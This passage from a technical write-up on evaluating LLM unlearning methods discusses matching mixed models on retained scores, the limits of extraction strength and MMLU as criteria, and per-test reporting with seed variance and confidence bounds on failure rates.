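| GradDiff | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Gradient ascent with a KL penalty | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| RMU | 0.71 | 0.40 |

Before mixing, the model unlearned with gradient ascent scored close to zero on both the retained and the forgotten data. Mixing in enough of the original model to restore the retained answers also brought back most of the forgotten ones. Comparing models at similar retained scores therefore keeps gradient ascent from getting credit for destroying the model. The match is only approximate, because retained scores range from 0.71 to 0.78.

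Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength because, among the measures they tried, it was the most consistent before and after attacks that try to recover forgotten knowledge. But it requires an exact match, so a model that gets everything right except the last token scores zero. It also covers only the kind of data the tester supplies, so two models with equal extraction strength on TOFU could still differ greatly in conversation.

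Matching on MMLU would be worse. The JensUn model that lost 97.3% of its retain score had a higher MMLU score than the original model, so the tester would set $\alpha = 1$ and mix nothing back in. The model would then enter the comparison with perfect forgetting and no apparent loss of capability. On LPF, RMU lost ten points on MMLU but generated better text than several other methods that lost only two. Matching on MMLU would undo much of RMU's unlearning while leaving those other methods almost unchanged.

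A better rule would require every important free-form score to stay close to the original's. If $S_j$ is the score on test $j$ and $\tau$ is the share that must survive, such as 0.95, then

$$\alpha^* = \max\{\alpha : S_j(\theta_\alpha) \ge \tau\, S_j(\theta_0) \text{ for every } j\}$$

The tests could include win rate, retain probes and mathematics. Wang and colleagues showed smooth control only for extraction strength, so extending it to these tests is a judgement. A tester would need to try several values of $\alpha$ and check that the other scores also change smoothly. The results describe the mixed model, so a developer who plans to release the unmixed one must test that too.

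### Reporting the results

A suite loses much of its value if the report reduces it to one number. In the book experiments, opposite failures produced nearly the same average, and SemEval's average would have put the SHA256 model first. A summary score can also leave out a test. Yüce and colleagues rank methods by forgetting minus retain loss, and on the larger Llama model JensUn came second with 88.3 points out of 100. The formula omits JensUn's win rate, which was 0.11. They print the win rate in the same table and mark it in red, so an attentive reader can see the problem.

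Publishing a separate score for each part of the suite, next to the original model's score, is better than combining them. A developer can set a minimum for each part before testing and refuse to release a model that misses any of them. The developer still has to choose how much loss is acceptable, but a good exam score can't make up for broken conversation.

Two unlearning runs with the same settings can give different models, so the report should show the spread over at least three training seeds where the budget allows. Yüce and colleagues had the budget for only single runs. Answers also vary when the program samples tokens at random, so the tester should use several sampling seeds, along with the settings that users will have. If a prompt leads to a loop in 20% of attempts, one answer will usually look fine, but five answers give a 67% chance of seeing at least one loop. The tester still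 needs new prompts, because repeated answers to one prompt don't test the model on other subjects.

Finally, finding no failures doesn't mean that there are none. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of roughly $3/n$:

| Prompts without a failure | Failure rate still possible at 95% confidence |
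|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A model that passes all 300 prompts could therefore still fail on about 1% of similar ones. At that rate, a chatbot that writes a million replies a day would produce 10,000 broken ones. The 1% limit also applies only to prompts like those in the test, so the nearby probes need a separate count.
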